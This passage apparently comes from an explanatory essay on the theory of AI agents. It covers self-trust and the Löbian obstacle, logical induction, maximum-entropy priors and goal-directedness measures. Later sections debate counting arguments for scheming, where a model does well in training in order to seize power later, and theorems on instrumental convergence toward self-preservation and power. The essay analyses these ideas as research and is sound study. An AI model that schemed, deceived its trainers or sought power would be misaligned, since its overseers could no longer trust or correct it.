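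The drawback is that the agent has to move on to a new theory at every step. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, points out that such an agent can trust a slightly altered successor but not an exact copy of itself, so it would want to rewrite itself whenever it examined its own code. Another construction, model polymorphism, lets an agent trust an exact copy, but only for a subset of its goals.

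The workshop summary also gives an example in which an agent must decide whether to trust its own earlier proof. The agent proves a difficult theorem, runs out of memory and writes the result in a notebook. A week later, it reads the entry and infers that it once had a proof. By Löb's theorem, it cannot conclude from this that the result is true. A person would just believe the notebook. One proposed fix is to have the agent act on "I have proved φ" as it would act on φ itself. This works for the notebook but doesn't remove the original obstacle.

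### Too much trust

Giving the agent link (3) as an extra axiom would make the theory inconsistent and would also justify some very bad decisions. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. The agent reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will still get pressed eventually. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting is fine. Since the same reasoning applies at every later moment, the agent never presses it.

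This is called the procrastination paradox. An agent that reasons in plain ZFC avoids it because the Löbian obstacle stops the agent from relying on its future self, so it presses the button. A solution to the obstacle must therefore let an agent trust its successors without letting each of them leave the work to the next. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* reports that the strongest attempted solutions usually lead to inconsistency, and weaker ones can lead to endless delay.

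One of the constructions in the 2013 tiling paper, known as Marcello's waterfall, does procrastinate in this way. Fallenstein's sequence does not, because it lets the agent trust a later self's proofs only of claims about what holds at every time. A later self's proof that the button gets pressed at some time therefore gives the agent no reason to wait. This restriction matters because many goals are about getting something done. Fallenstein and Soares partly get around it by giving the agent a goal in which later rewards count for less. They show how to restate "this plan does at least as well as the default" as a claim of the permitted form.

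### Trust in degrees

An agent that reasons with probabilities only has to judge a successor's conclusions likely to be true, not certain. Löb's theorem is about proof, so it does not carry over directly to such an agent, but exact self-knowledge causes a similar problem. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers a reasoner that is certain of whatever it can prove and, whenever it is certain of something, is certain that it is certain. Let λ be the sentence "this reasoner is not certain of λ". If the reasoner were certain of λ, it would also be certain that it was certain of λ, and so would be certain that λ was false. A consistent reasoner cannot be certain of both λ and its negation, so it is not certain of λ. But this conclusion is λ itself, so the reasoner has proved λ and must be certain of it, which is a contradiction.

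A system that Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász described in 2013 avoids this by making self-knowledge very slightly imprecise. If the system gives φ a probability strictly between two fractions *a* and *b*, it is certain that it does:

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1.

The system need not know the exact probabilities it assigns. Suppose P is the system's own probability assignment, and it evaluates the sentence "P gives this sentence a probability below 1". The system gives this sentence probability 1, so it is certain that the sentence's probability is below 1. It is also certain that this probability is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on. The system is wrong that the probability is below 1, but its error is smaller than any positive amount it can name.

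This form of self-trust is consistent, but Fallenstein and Soares report that the system procrastinates in almost the same way as the proof-based ones, and no computer could run it.

Other researchers have weakened the agent's self-knowledge instead. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) models agents that do not always know whether they know something, which removes one of the conditions that Löb's theorem needs. This may suit people fairly well, but it is less help to an agent that acts on formal proofs, because whenever a theory like ZFC proves a statement, it also proves that the statement has a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers reasoners that make estimates and revise them in light of new arguments. If such a reasoner learned that a good argument for φ existed, it could raise its estimate without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not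 seem to rule this out, since the reasoner could still revise its estimate later, but nobody has yet proved that it works.

### A reasoner that trusts its future self

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the most developed account of probabilistic self-trust. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner that gives φ a probability of 0.3 will buy or sell shares in φ for 30 cents each. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. If the reasoner kept missing a pattern in mathematics, a trader could exploit that, so the reasoner has to learn the pattern. For example, unless there is a quick way to calculate the distant digits of π, the reasoner learns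 to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular one is a 7.

Garrabrant and colleagues give a computer program that meets this standard and prove that any such reasoner comes to trust its own future beliefs. Roughly,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*,

where the bar means "given that" and ≳ means "at least, with an error that shrinks over time". A logical inductor might think φ unlikely today. If it learned that it would later consider φ more than 95% likely, it would raise its own probability to at least about 95%. It does this without knowing what its future self will have discovered, which is just what Vingean reflection requires.

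This is stronger than expecting one's beliefs to stay the same on average. Someone could be 50% sure of φ now, but expect to become certain of φ if φ is false and certain of not-φ if φ is true. Their expected future belief in φ is still 50%, but they have no faith in their future judgement.

The theorem makes an exception for paradoxes. Let φ be the statement "my future self will give φ a probability below 0.5". If the reasoner learns that its future self will give φ exactly 0.5, it knows that φ is false and should not defer, because it has information that its future self lacked when forming that belief. The theorem handles such cases by letting the reasoner know its future probabilities only to a limited precision.

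Gödel's theorem prevents the reasoner from proving that its underlying theory is consistent. But if the theory is consistent, the reasoner still learns to expect no contradiction within any length of time that a computer could specify, however long.

These results hold in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues give only poor bounds on how long that is. They call their program theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. The program also forms beliefs without choosing actions, so the trust is between an earlier and a later stage of the same reasoner. Trusting a successor with a different design or different goals would require another argument.

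### Agents that would leave themselves alone

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) extends this work to the choice of actions. It defines one agent as trusting another if the first, given the chance to modify the second, would prefer not to. The paper applies this definition to updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation.

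Trust is easy to prove if the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at the start. Any plan that involves self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent gains nothing by modifying itself as long as its reward depends only on its behaviour. But this agent never has to trust a choice it cannot foresee, because it has already fixed all its future choices.

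Demski and colleagues therefore turn to an agent that makes one decision at a time. Such an agent can have good reason to modify itself. Suppose it must choose a button twice, with no memory of its first choice, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, and it would do better to modify itself to press green both times. The researchers assume that traps like this do not arise and that each self-modification can change only one later choice. Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it knows only the rule by which it will choose later and not what it will choose.

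This proof relies heavily on an assumption that Demski and colleagues call "Faith in Joint Argmax". The agent must rate "whatever my rule picks later" at least as highly as the best later action it can currently identify. They admit that this is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and that it nearly violates Vinge's principle. A real agent might well underrate its future choice. Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that such an agent may prefer to modify itself, by up to the size of its error. If it underrates its later choice by 3 units of utility, it may prefer a self-modification by as much as 3 units. This preference would disappear only if the agent's errors shrank towards zero as it learned, for every choice it could modify.

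### Does any of this apply to real systems?

Today's AI systems do not look for a formal proof before they act. The most capable are neural networks, and nobody wrote down the rules by which they make decisions, so an observer cannot establish anything like (1) by reading their code. Fallenstein and Soares accept that their agents are unrealistic but study them for two reasons. First, an AI system about to make a dangerous change to its own code would need to be extremely confident about the result, and engineers use formal proof to get that kind of confidence in things like autopilot software. Second, Fallenstein and Soares expect similar problems to appear in systems that don't use proofs.

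The second reason has held up fairly well for procrastination, which requires only that an agent trust its future self enough, but less well for the Löbian obstacle, since logical inductors do trust their later beliefs. After the move to probabilities, the agent still needs some assumption about its successor's judgement that it cannot fully justify, like the one Demski and colleagues make.

The first reason may be becoming stronger. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in software verification and language models makes it worth revisiting programs that modify themselves. If each modification had to come with a proof, people could establish properties of the whole system even as it kept changing. This would work for properties that someone can state precisely, such as "never writes outside this folder", but nobody knows how to write "never deceives its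 users" as a formula.

When an agent's goal concerns its environment, any proof that an action serves the goal also depends on an assumed prior over possible environments, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes. If the prior is badly wrong, the agent may take a terrible action even though the proof is valid.

Designers may also be able to avoid the obstacle by not letting the system rewrite every part of itself. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, Demski's call for help with this research, suggests keeping part of the learning algorithm fixed while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. The system would then never have to approve a replacement for that part, though its designers would have to get it right the first time.

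### An observer who cannot read the design

The Löbian obstacle is little problem for an outside observer. A mathematician who believes that everything provable in ZFC is true can accept what an agent proves in ZFC, as Fallenstein and Soares do when they explain in ordinary language why their design is safe. The obstacle only stops an observer who has to derive this trust inside the agent's own theory.

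An outside observer lacks the premise these proofs need. The parent knew (1) because it had read the code, and the agent in Demski and colleagues' theorem knows its own decision rule. Someone who sees only behaviour cannot tell an agent that acts only on valid proofs from one that has happened to act safely so far.

The observer can still ask the agent for proofs. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, an agent checks every proposal before acting on it, so the suggester could be anything. A person could check a superior agent's proposals in the same way. *Paradoxes of rational agency* similarly proposes letting a successor think but not act, as an assistant that proves theorems. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the observer can be far less capable than the agent. But the agent can then do only what someone has managed to specify and had time to check.

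An observer may also learn to trust an agent from its record. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant and colleagues compare a logical inductor to G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of brilliant but unproved claims from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy starts to believe new ones long before he can check them. The matching theorem shows that if a fast program outputs only provable statements, a logical inductor will eventually learn to believe each new one about as soon as it appears, even if the proof would take far longer to find.

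This result comes closer than the others to the situation of someone outside the agent, but it makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the program is fast enough for a trader to run, which gives the inductor access to the source of the claims, access that Hardy lacked. The second is that every claim is provable. A source that made a thousand correct claims and then a false one would violate this second assumption, and an observer who had seen only the first thousand could not tell.

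## Equal probabilities, maximum entropy and counting arguments

An observer who cannot read an agent's design, check its proofs or consult a long record of its choices still has to start from some prior. How the observer decides what the possibilities are can determine the answer, even under the principle of indifference, which gives them all equal probability and looks like the most modest place to start.

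### Equal shares of what?

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated the problem with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. An observer who knows nothing else about the factory wants the probability that the next cube will have a side of at most half a foot. If all side lengths are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But these are also the cubes whose faces have an area of at most a quarter of a square foot, so if all areas are equally likely, the answer is 1/4. Their volume is at most an eighth of a cubic foot, so if all volumes are equally likely, the answer is 1/8. All three answers follow from applying the principle correctly to the same cubes. Philosophers call this the partition problem, because the answer depends on how the observer divides up the possibilities.

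The same thing happens with agents. Suppose an agent can either shut itself down or keep running and bring about any one of *n* final outcomes. The observer knows nothing about what the agent values. If the observer assigns equal probabilities to the agent's two possible first actions, the probability that it shuts down is 1/2.

The observer could instead spread probability over the agent's goals. There are *n* + 1 final outcomes, counting shutdown, and the agent picks the one it values most. If its utilities for these outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each outcome is equally likely to be the best, with probability 1/(*n* + 1). The agent then shuts down with probability 1/10 if *n* is 9, and 1/1,000 if *n* is 999. General theorems about agents with randomly drawn goals build on calculations like this one.

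So an observer who claims only to be spreading probability evenly could mean 50% or 0.1%. The calculation over goals seems better because it uses the observer's knowledge that the agent chooses its first action for the sake of the outcome, but it also depends on how the observer divides up the outcomes. If the agent could keep running to make either paperclips or staples, *n* is 2 and the probability of shutdown is 1/3. If the paperclips come in 50 colours and the observer lists each colour as a separate outcome, *n* is 51 and the probability falls to 1/52. That would be right if the agent might care about colour as much as anything else, but if it is indifferent to colour, the 50 utilities are all the same and the probability is still 1/3. An observer who treats the utilities as independent is therefore already guessing what the agent might care about.

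### Maximum entropy

Maximum entropy picks the most spread-out distribution that fits the evidence, and entropy measures the spread. For a probability distribution *p*, it is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

where the sum runs over all the possibilities *a*. It is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all of them are equally likely. With no evidence, the rule therefore gives equal probabilities.

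The physicist E. T. Jaynes, the rule's best-known advocate, used the example of a die whose rolls average 4.5, when a fair die would average 3.5. Many distributions have this average. A die that landed on 4 half the time and on 5 half the time would have it, but an observer who believed in that die would be ruling out the other four faces for no reason. The maximum-entropy answer keeps them all:

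| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Each face is about 1.45 times as likely as the one before it.

The same reasoning works for an agent if utilities take the place of the numbers on the die. Suppose the observer knows the agent's utility *U*(*a*) for each action, and knows from its results that it gets an expected utility of *u*. The observer wants the highest entropy for which the probabilities add up to 1 and the expected utility is *u*. The standard method is to add each condition to the quantity being maximised, with an unknown multiplier:

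−Σ *p*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + β(Σ *p*(*a*)*U*(*a*) − *u*) − λ(Σ *p*(*a*) − 1).

At the maximum, a tiny change in any *p*(*a*) makes no difference, so

−log *p*(*a*) − 1 + β*U*(*a*) − λ = 0.

The logarithm of each probability is therefore β*U*(*a*) plus a constant, which means that

*p*(*a*) = exp(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*b*)),

with the sum below the line running over all actions *b*. The number β measures competence, and the observer sets it to whatever value gives the right *u*. For three actions with utilities 0, 1 and 2, the rule gives:

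| β | Utility 0 | Utility 1 | Utility 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.95 |

Other researchers reach nearly the same formula by modelling the agent itself. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), an agent has a default way of behaving, *q*, and is penalised for departing from it. The best trade-off between utility and penalty is to choose each action with a probability proportional to *q*(*a*) exp(κ*U*(*a*)), where κ is larger when the penalty is weaker. As κ approaches zero, the agent's behaviour approaches its default. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives a similar rule from axioms about preferences. It applies the usual axioms only to chance in the environment, not to the agent's own randomness, because an ordinary maximiser of expected utility would never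 knowingly take a worse action.

For Jaynes, the probabilities describe what the observer doesn't know, so an observer can assign an action a probability of 0.67 even if the agent has already decided what to do. The formula is much riskier as a theory of how agents behave, because it implies that mistakes become exponentially rarer as they become more serious. KataGo's mistakes did not fit that pattern, since it kept losing huge groups of stones to its adversary.

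The partition problem also remains. Suppose the action with utility 0 comes in 20 trivially different versions and the observer lists them separately. The agent is unchanged and its expected utility is still 1.58, but the rule now gives a probability of 0.17 to the worst kind of action, 0.08 to the middle one and 0.75 to the best. The observer can avoid this by using a default *q* in which the 20 versions share the weight of a single action, but then has to justify *q*, which is a prior.

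Competence makes the observer's distribution over an agent's actions uneven only if the observer knows the utilities. There are six ways to assign the utilities 0, 1 and 2 to three actions. If the observer thinks all six are equally likely, each action gets a probability of exactly 1/3, however competent the agent is. Competence does make the agent's second choice easier to predict from its first. If the same three actions come up again and the agent's errors are independent, an agent with β = 3 repeats its first choice with probability 0.91, compared with 0.51 for β = 1 and 0.33 for an agent that chooses at random.

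### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

The exp(β*U*) rule can also be used to measure how well a proposed goal explains an agent's behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict it. They take a utility function, work out the maximum-entropy behaviour for every level of competence, and keep the level that best fits the agent. The score is how much better the behaviour at that level predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does.

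In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best fit is β = log 2, which gives a probability of exactly 0.8 that the mouse goes towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the probability this model gives to the mouse's actual choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would get the same score, because β can be negative and the location of the cheese perfectly predicts which way either mouse goes.

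If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the measure uses the highest-scoring one from some set. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without the wind blowing it off a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, and measured an optimal agent at each size. As the goal grew, the true utility function scored lower, since an agent can reach a large target without aiming carefully. But when they used a neural network to find the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent headed for the nearest part of the goal, so it looked as if it wanted only those squares. An observer who relied on this search would have predicted the agent well on that grid but misidentified its goal.

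An agent's score depends heavily on which utility functions the observer allows. If utility can depend on the actions themselves, any agent that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because the observer can say it wants to do exactly what it does. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) makes a similar point about a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. Anything counts as an agent that maximises this function, so describing something that way makes no prediction that could be false.

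Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, press this objection further. The measure can't be applied until someone specifies whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If there is no cheese in the maze, every way of moving fits the goal of getting cheese equally well. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such scores only show how well a formal model fits a system, and so cannot be objective. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, since on Dennett's view a goal only has to be useful for prediction. But an observer may find several goals equally useful until the situation changes.

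*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes effort from ability by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities, which the researchers estimate separately. Random performance scores 0 and full use of its abilities scores 1. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 at building a tall tower of them if it does its best. A score above 1 means that the researchers have underestimated the model's abilities, which is a real danger with a superior agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that experiments on behaviour can identify a goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions, such as perfect optimisation and perfect generalisation to new environments. Agents built from language models are unlikely to meet these assumptions.

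### The counting argument for scheming

In AI safety, the most heated dispute about assigning equal probabilities concerns scheming. A schemer is a model that performs well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. Carlsmith (2023) asks in *Scheming AIs* whether ordinary training would produce one. Such training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which improves a network's performance by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps.

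Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within a fixed period, called an episode. A model could do well because it values getting coins during the episode, something very closely tied to that, or the reward itself. These goals are all fairly specific, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since collecting coins now would keep it in a position to pursue that goal later. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training. In what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, it follows directly that, other things being equal, SGD will probably select a schemer.

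He does not accept that step, because it assumes that SGD picks evenly among individual models, when SGD might favour one class of models over another. Suppose Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and someone wants to guess where he had dinner. If Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have gone to a Mexican restaurant anyway. If the guesser doesn't know Bob's taste, they may be inclined to spread probability over types of food instead of over restaurants, although the number of restaurants still seems to matter a little.

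Training may easily overcome even an enormous difference in the number of goals of each kind. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and that each step of SGD can cut the space of remaining goals in half. A hundred steps would then cancel the advantage, and training a very large model may take more than a million. Carlsmith admits that he invented the ratio, but the example shows why we can infer little from the number of possible goals without knowing how strongly training selects among them.

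The hazy counting argument is the version that persuades Carlsmith. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still get high reward, so without a good account of why training would avoid this, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals that could lead to scheming makes the possibility less arbitrary. By contrast, he wouldn't give much weight to the idea that a model would game its training to get its developers a pay rise, because that depends on one odd goal. Carlsmith calls the hazy argument unprincipled and even wonders whether scheming seems likely to him only because people around him discuss it so much. Still, in *Summing up Scheming AIs (Section 5)*, he judges that a fairly large part of the overall case for expecting schemers depends on some form of counting.

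### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A network overfits if it fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitted one can do almost anything on examples it hasn't seen. There are therefore more networks that overfit than generalise, so SGD should select one that overfits. This argument has the same form as the strict counting argument, but its conclusion is false.

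They work through a case in which researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems, counting numbers with leading zeros, and 19,999 possible answers. The training set had 992 problems. The number of functions that answer all 992 correctly and do anything whatever on the rest is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

a number with about 430 million digits. If SGD picked one at random, it would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. The chance of its getting more than half of them right is roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000. Yet networks trained on this problem do generalise.

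Real networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, as shown by an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that Belrose and Pope describe. The team trained networks in the usual way but added a reward for getting a separate set of examples wrong. The resulting "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would give 50%. Their parameters were often close to those of the network that ordinary SGD found, which scored 98.5%. So bad solutions lie near the good one, but ordinary SGD reliably misses them.

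Inductive bias explains this. It is whatever makes a learning process prefer one solution to another when both fit the data. Larger networks usually generalise better, but if the counting argument worked they would generalise worse, since they can represent more bad functions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) shows the same pattern with simple curves. When a curve has few adjustable parameters, its error on new data depends heavily on how many there are. Once it has more than it needs to fit the data exactly, adding parameters makes little difference, but changing the inductive bias can raise or lower the error.

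The parody refutes the strict argument as a general way of reasoning about trained networks. It is less damaging to the hazy version, because before anyone had trained large networks, it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously, and textbooks did. Similarly, suppose Bob's town has many more cinemas than golf courses, and he spent last Saturday playing golf. Someone guessing where he ate would learn from this that Bob doesn't choose at random, but not that he dislikes Chinese food.

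Scheming also differs from overfitting in that a held-out test would not expose it. A network that has memorised its training data does badly on held-out data, whereas a schemer has an incentive to do well on any test that resembles training. Networks' ability to generalise shows that SGD is biased towards some functions over others. It would be evidence against scheming in particular only if it also showed that SGD favours honest motives among models that behave equally well.

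Belrose and Pope give two reasons to think so. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to learn. They also argue that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on a subtle sign that it could get away with it. The point about depth is weaker now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they act. The second argument is more interesting, but a person with one steady aim may also behave very differently when a situation changes slightly. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%. Rejecting a bad argument for a high probability does not by itself support a low one, so this figure depends on their briefer arguments about inductive bias.

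### Are goals the right thing to count?

The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope quote, proposes a restriction that could rescue the principle of indifference. If one variable explains another, he says, we should spread probability evenly over the explanatory one. If the cube factory works by setting a side length, the side explains the volume, and 1/2 is the right answer. We can use the same rule to choose between the two calculations about shutdown. If an agent's utilities explain its action, the observer should spread probability evenly over the utilities, which gives 1/(*n* + 1).

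Huemer's rule might also protect the counting argument from the parody. Overfitting is a kind of behaviour, and if goals explain behaviour, one can count goals without counting behaviours. Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's view, but they think many people who worry about scheming rely on something like it. Those people picture an AI as having a "goal slot" with swappable contents and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are fundamental in this way goal realism. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many habits, which different situations trigger, and that talking about its goals is just a way to summarise those habits.

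They give several reasons. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable parts, and a fully separate goal slot would require the network to keep information that is useful only for goals it doesn't have. Even a system with an explicit objective might not pursue it in any broad sense. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many possible plans, scores each with a network trained to estimate the risk of a malpractice suit, and chooses the plan with the lowest score. With enough plans to choose from, the system would find ones that the network wrongly scores as low-risk, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits.

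Their last example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at little black dots. Where the dots are nearly always flies, natural selection cannot favor one target over the other. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope answer that the frog has no precise inner goal for evolution to get right. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and they say the same of SGD.

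A collection of habits seems a fair description of a frog, but it fits human beings less well. Someone who buys a plane ticket because they want to be in New York would take the train if the flights were full, and their goal predicts this better than a list of their travel habits would. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that goals combine in a way that behaviours do not. A rat that wants a big yellow cheese and a small blue one has a best route, and so does a rat that wants the yellow cheese and a small pink one. Joining the two routes will not generally give the best route for a rat that wants all three. An agent that can combine familiar goals and still act sensibly is therefore hard to describe as a collection of habits. A network trained as a whole could still have separable parts, since evolution shaped organisms as a whole and they ended up with quite separate organs.

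Resolving the dispute about goal realism would settle less than both sides might hope. If goals are only summaries of behaviour, the observer still wants to know what the agent will do in situations unlike its training, like that of a frog facing black dots that are not flies. Belrose and Pope list this among the major open questions for their own view. If goals are real and explain behaviour, the agent's training in turn explains the goals. Huemer's rule is to start from the more fundamental level, so even a goal realist should spread probability over facts about training, such as the network's initial parameters, and work out which goals follow.

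### Counting with a measure

Defenders of counting reply that their argument needs a measure, a rule that assigns a weight to each set of possibilities, rather than indifference over functions or goals. Every segment of a line contains infinitely many points, so counting points can't show which of two segments is larger, but measuring their lengths can. Carlsmith notes that the space of goals is similarly infinite and that his "count" is a loose stand-in for a measure.

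Counting with a sensible measure can also avoid the parody's conclusion. Suppose a program is a string of 20 bits. A general rule for addition takes up 8 bits and ignores the other 12, so 2¹² = 4,096 programs compute it. Memorising the training answers takes up 15 bits, and the remaining 5 determine what happens on new problems, so there are 2⁵ = 32 memorising programs. These compute up to 32 different functions, compared with one for the general rule, but 128 times as many programs compute the general rule because a simple function leaves more bits free. This is why some commenters under the essay, writing in or after August 2025, treat counting and simplicity as two views of the same thing. Carlsmith likewise reports that Evan Hubinger, who has used counting arguments for scheming, measures an algorithm's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write it.

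Applying this measure to goals can bring the worry back. One of these comments argues that it takes a longer description to specify helpfulness as the goal than to specify that the goal is whatever happens to be in memory. Suppose that, out of the same 20 bits, any capable planner needs 10 and the goal of being helpful needs another 6. That leaves 4 free bits, and so 16 helpful programs. If pretending to be helpful takes 3 extra bits and the goal can be anything in memory, 7 bits are free and there are 128 schemers. If pretending takes 8 bits, there are only 4. The conclusion depends on how many bits pretending takes, and nobody knows how to measure that in a real network.

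The answer changes again if the measure penalises slow programs. A schemer has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling, which takes more computation than honesty. According to the same comment, this is evidence against scheming, but it may be extremely weak. The comment also says that people who argue about scheming usually assume a model that can already plan and deceive, so it is irrelevant that few random networks can.

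A critic in the same discussion argues that counting possibilities is no longer informative once a measure makes some far likelier than others. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but an observer can be quite confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The reply is that one can multiply the number of possibilities by their weights, and that on every reasonable measure anyone can define, most of the weight falls on goals that people would not want. The critic objects that the same reasoning would rule out SGD producing image recognition and helpful assistants, which it routinely does.

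The claim about every reasonable measure is the strongest form of the counting argument, and some people still defended it in 2026. It is hard to assess because it counts measures, which raises the question of how to weigh them. It also leaves out selection, which can make a rare property common, as it did with the legs of mice. The argument does establish that anyone who expects a trained agent to have one particular goal should be able to say what in its training would pick that goal out. *Math for AI safety* warns that the obvious answer, that an agent trained on a reward will adopt the reward as its utility function, is only an assumption. It adds that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

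## What follows if the agent's goals are drawn at random

An observer who cannot tell which goal an agent has may still predict its behaviour if most of its possible goals would lead it to take the same action. Instrumental convergence would make this possible. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012, that highly capable artificial agents will tend to protect their existence, resist changes to their goals, improve their abilities and acquire resources. Many later writers put the thesis in terms of power, since each of these makes an agent better able to get what it wants.

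The thesis would let an observer make a prediction about an agent without knowing its goals. The observer spreads probability over the possible goals, much as the principle of indifference recommends, and works out which actions would best serve most of them. Since 2021, researchers have tried to prove that this works, but their results depend a good deal on how they define a random goal.

### What would help an agent and what it will do

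Bostrom's statement of the thesis conflates two claims. One is that certain things, such as resources, would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals. The other is that many agents will therefore pursue them. As Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their projects, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take years and probably fail.

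Some people answer that a superintelligence could get such things with only minor drawbacks. Gallow replies that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are minor is already assuming something about the agent's goals. This seems only half right, because although an agent's goals determine how much it minds spending a year on something, the time it takes and the chance of failure depend on the agent's ability.

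Agents may also have more than one goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that whether an action promotes a goal depends on which other action it is compared with. Doing nothing can't always be the baseline. If a job applicant will get the job as long as they do nothing, then doing nothing promotes their goal perfectly, even though it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Acquiring vast resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but this is worrying only if those are the agent's only options. The worrying comparison is between vast and moderate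 resources, and for many goals neither is better than the other. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible is different from the gum buyer. The degree of instrumental convergence depends on how common each type of goal is, which nobody can determine by listing examples. The theorems use a probability distribution over goals instead of examples.

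### Keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best-known theorems of this kind in 2021. In their model, which Thorstad restates in simplified form, an agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state.

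A policy's visit distribution is the total number of visits the agent makes to each state, with later visits discounted by γ per time step, as rewards are. If γ is 0.9 and an agent starts in state A, moves to B and stays there, it makes 1 visit to A and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted visits to B. The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the discounted visits to each state times the reward there.

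Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

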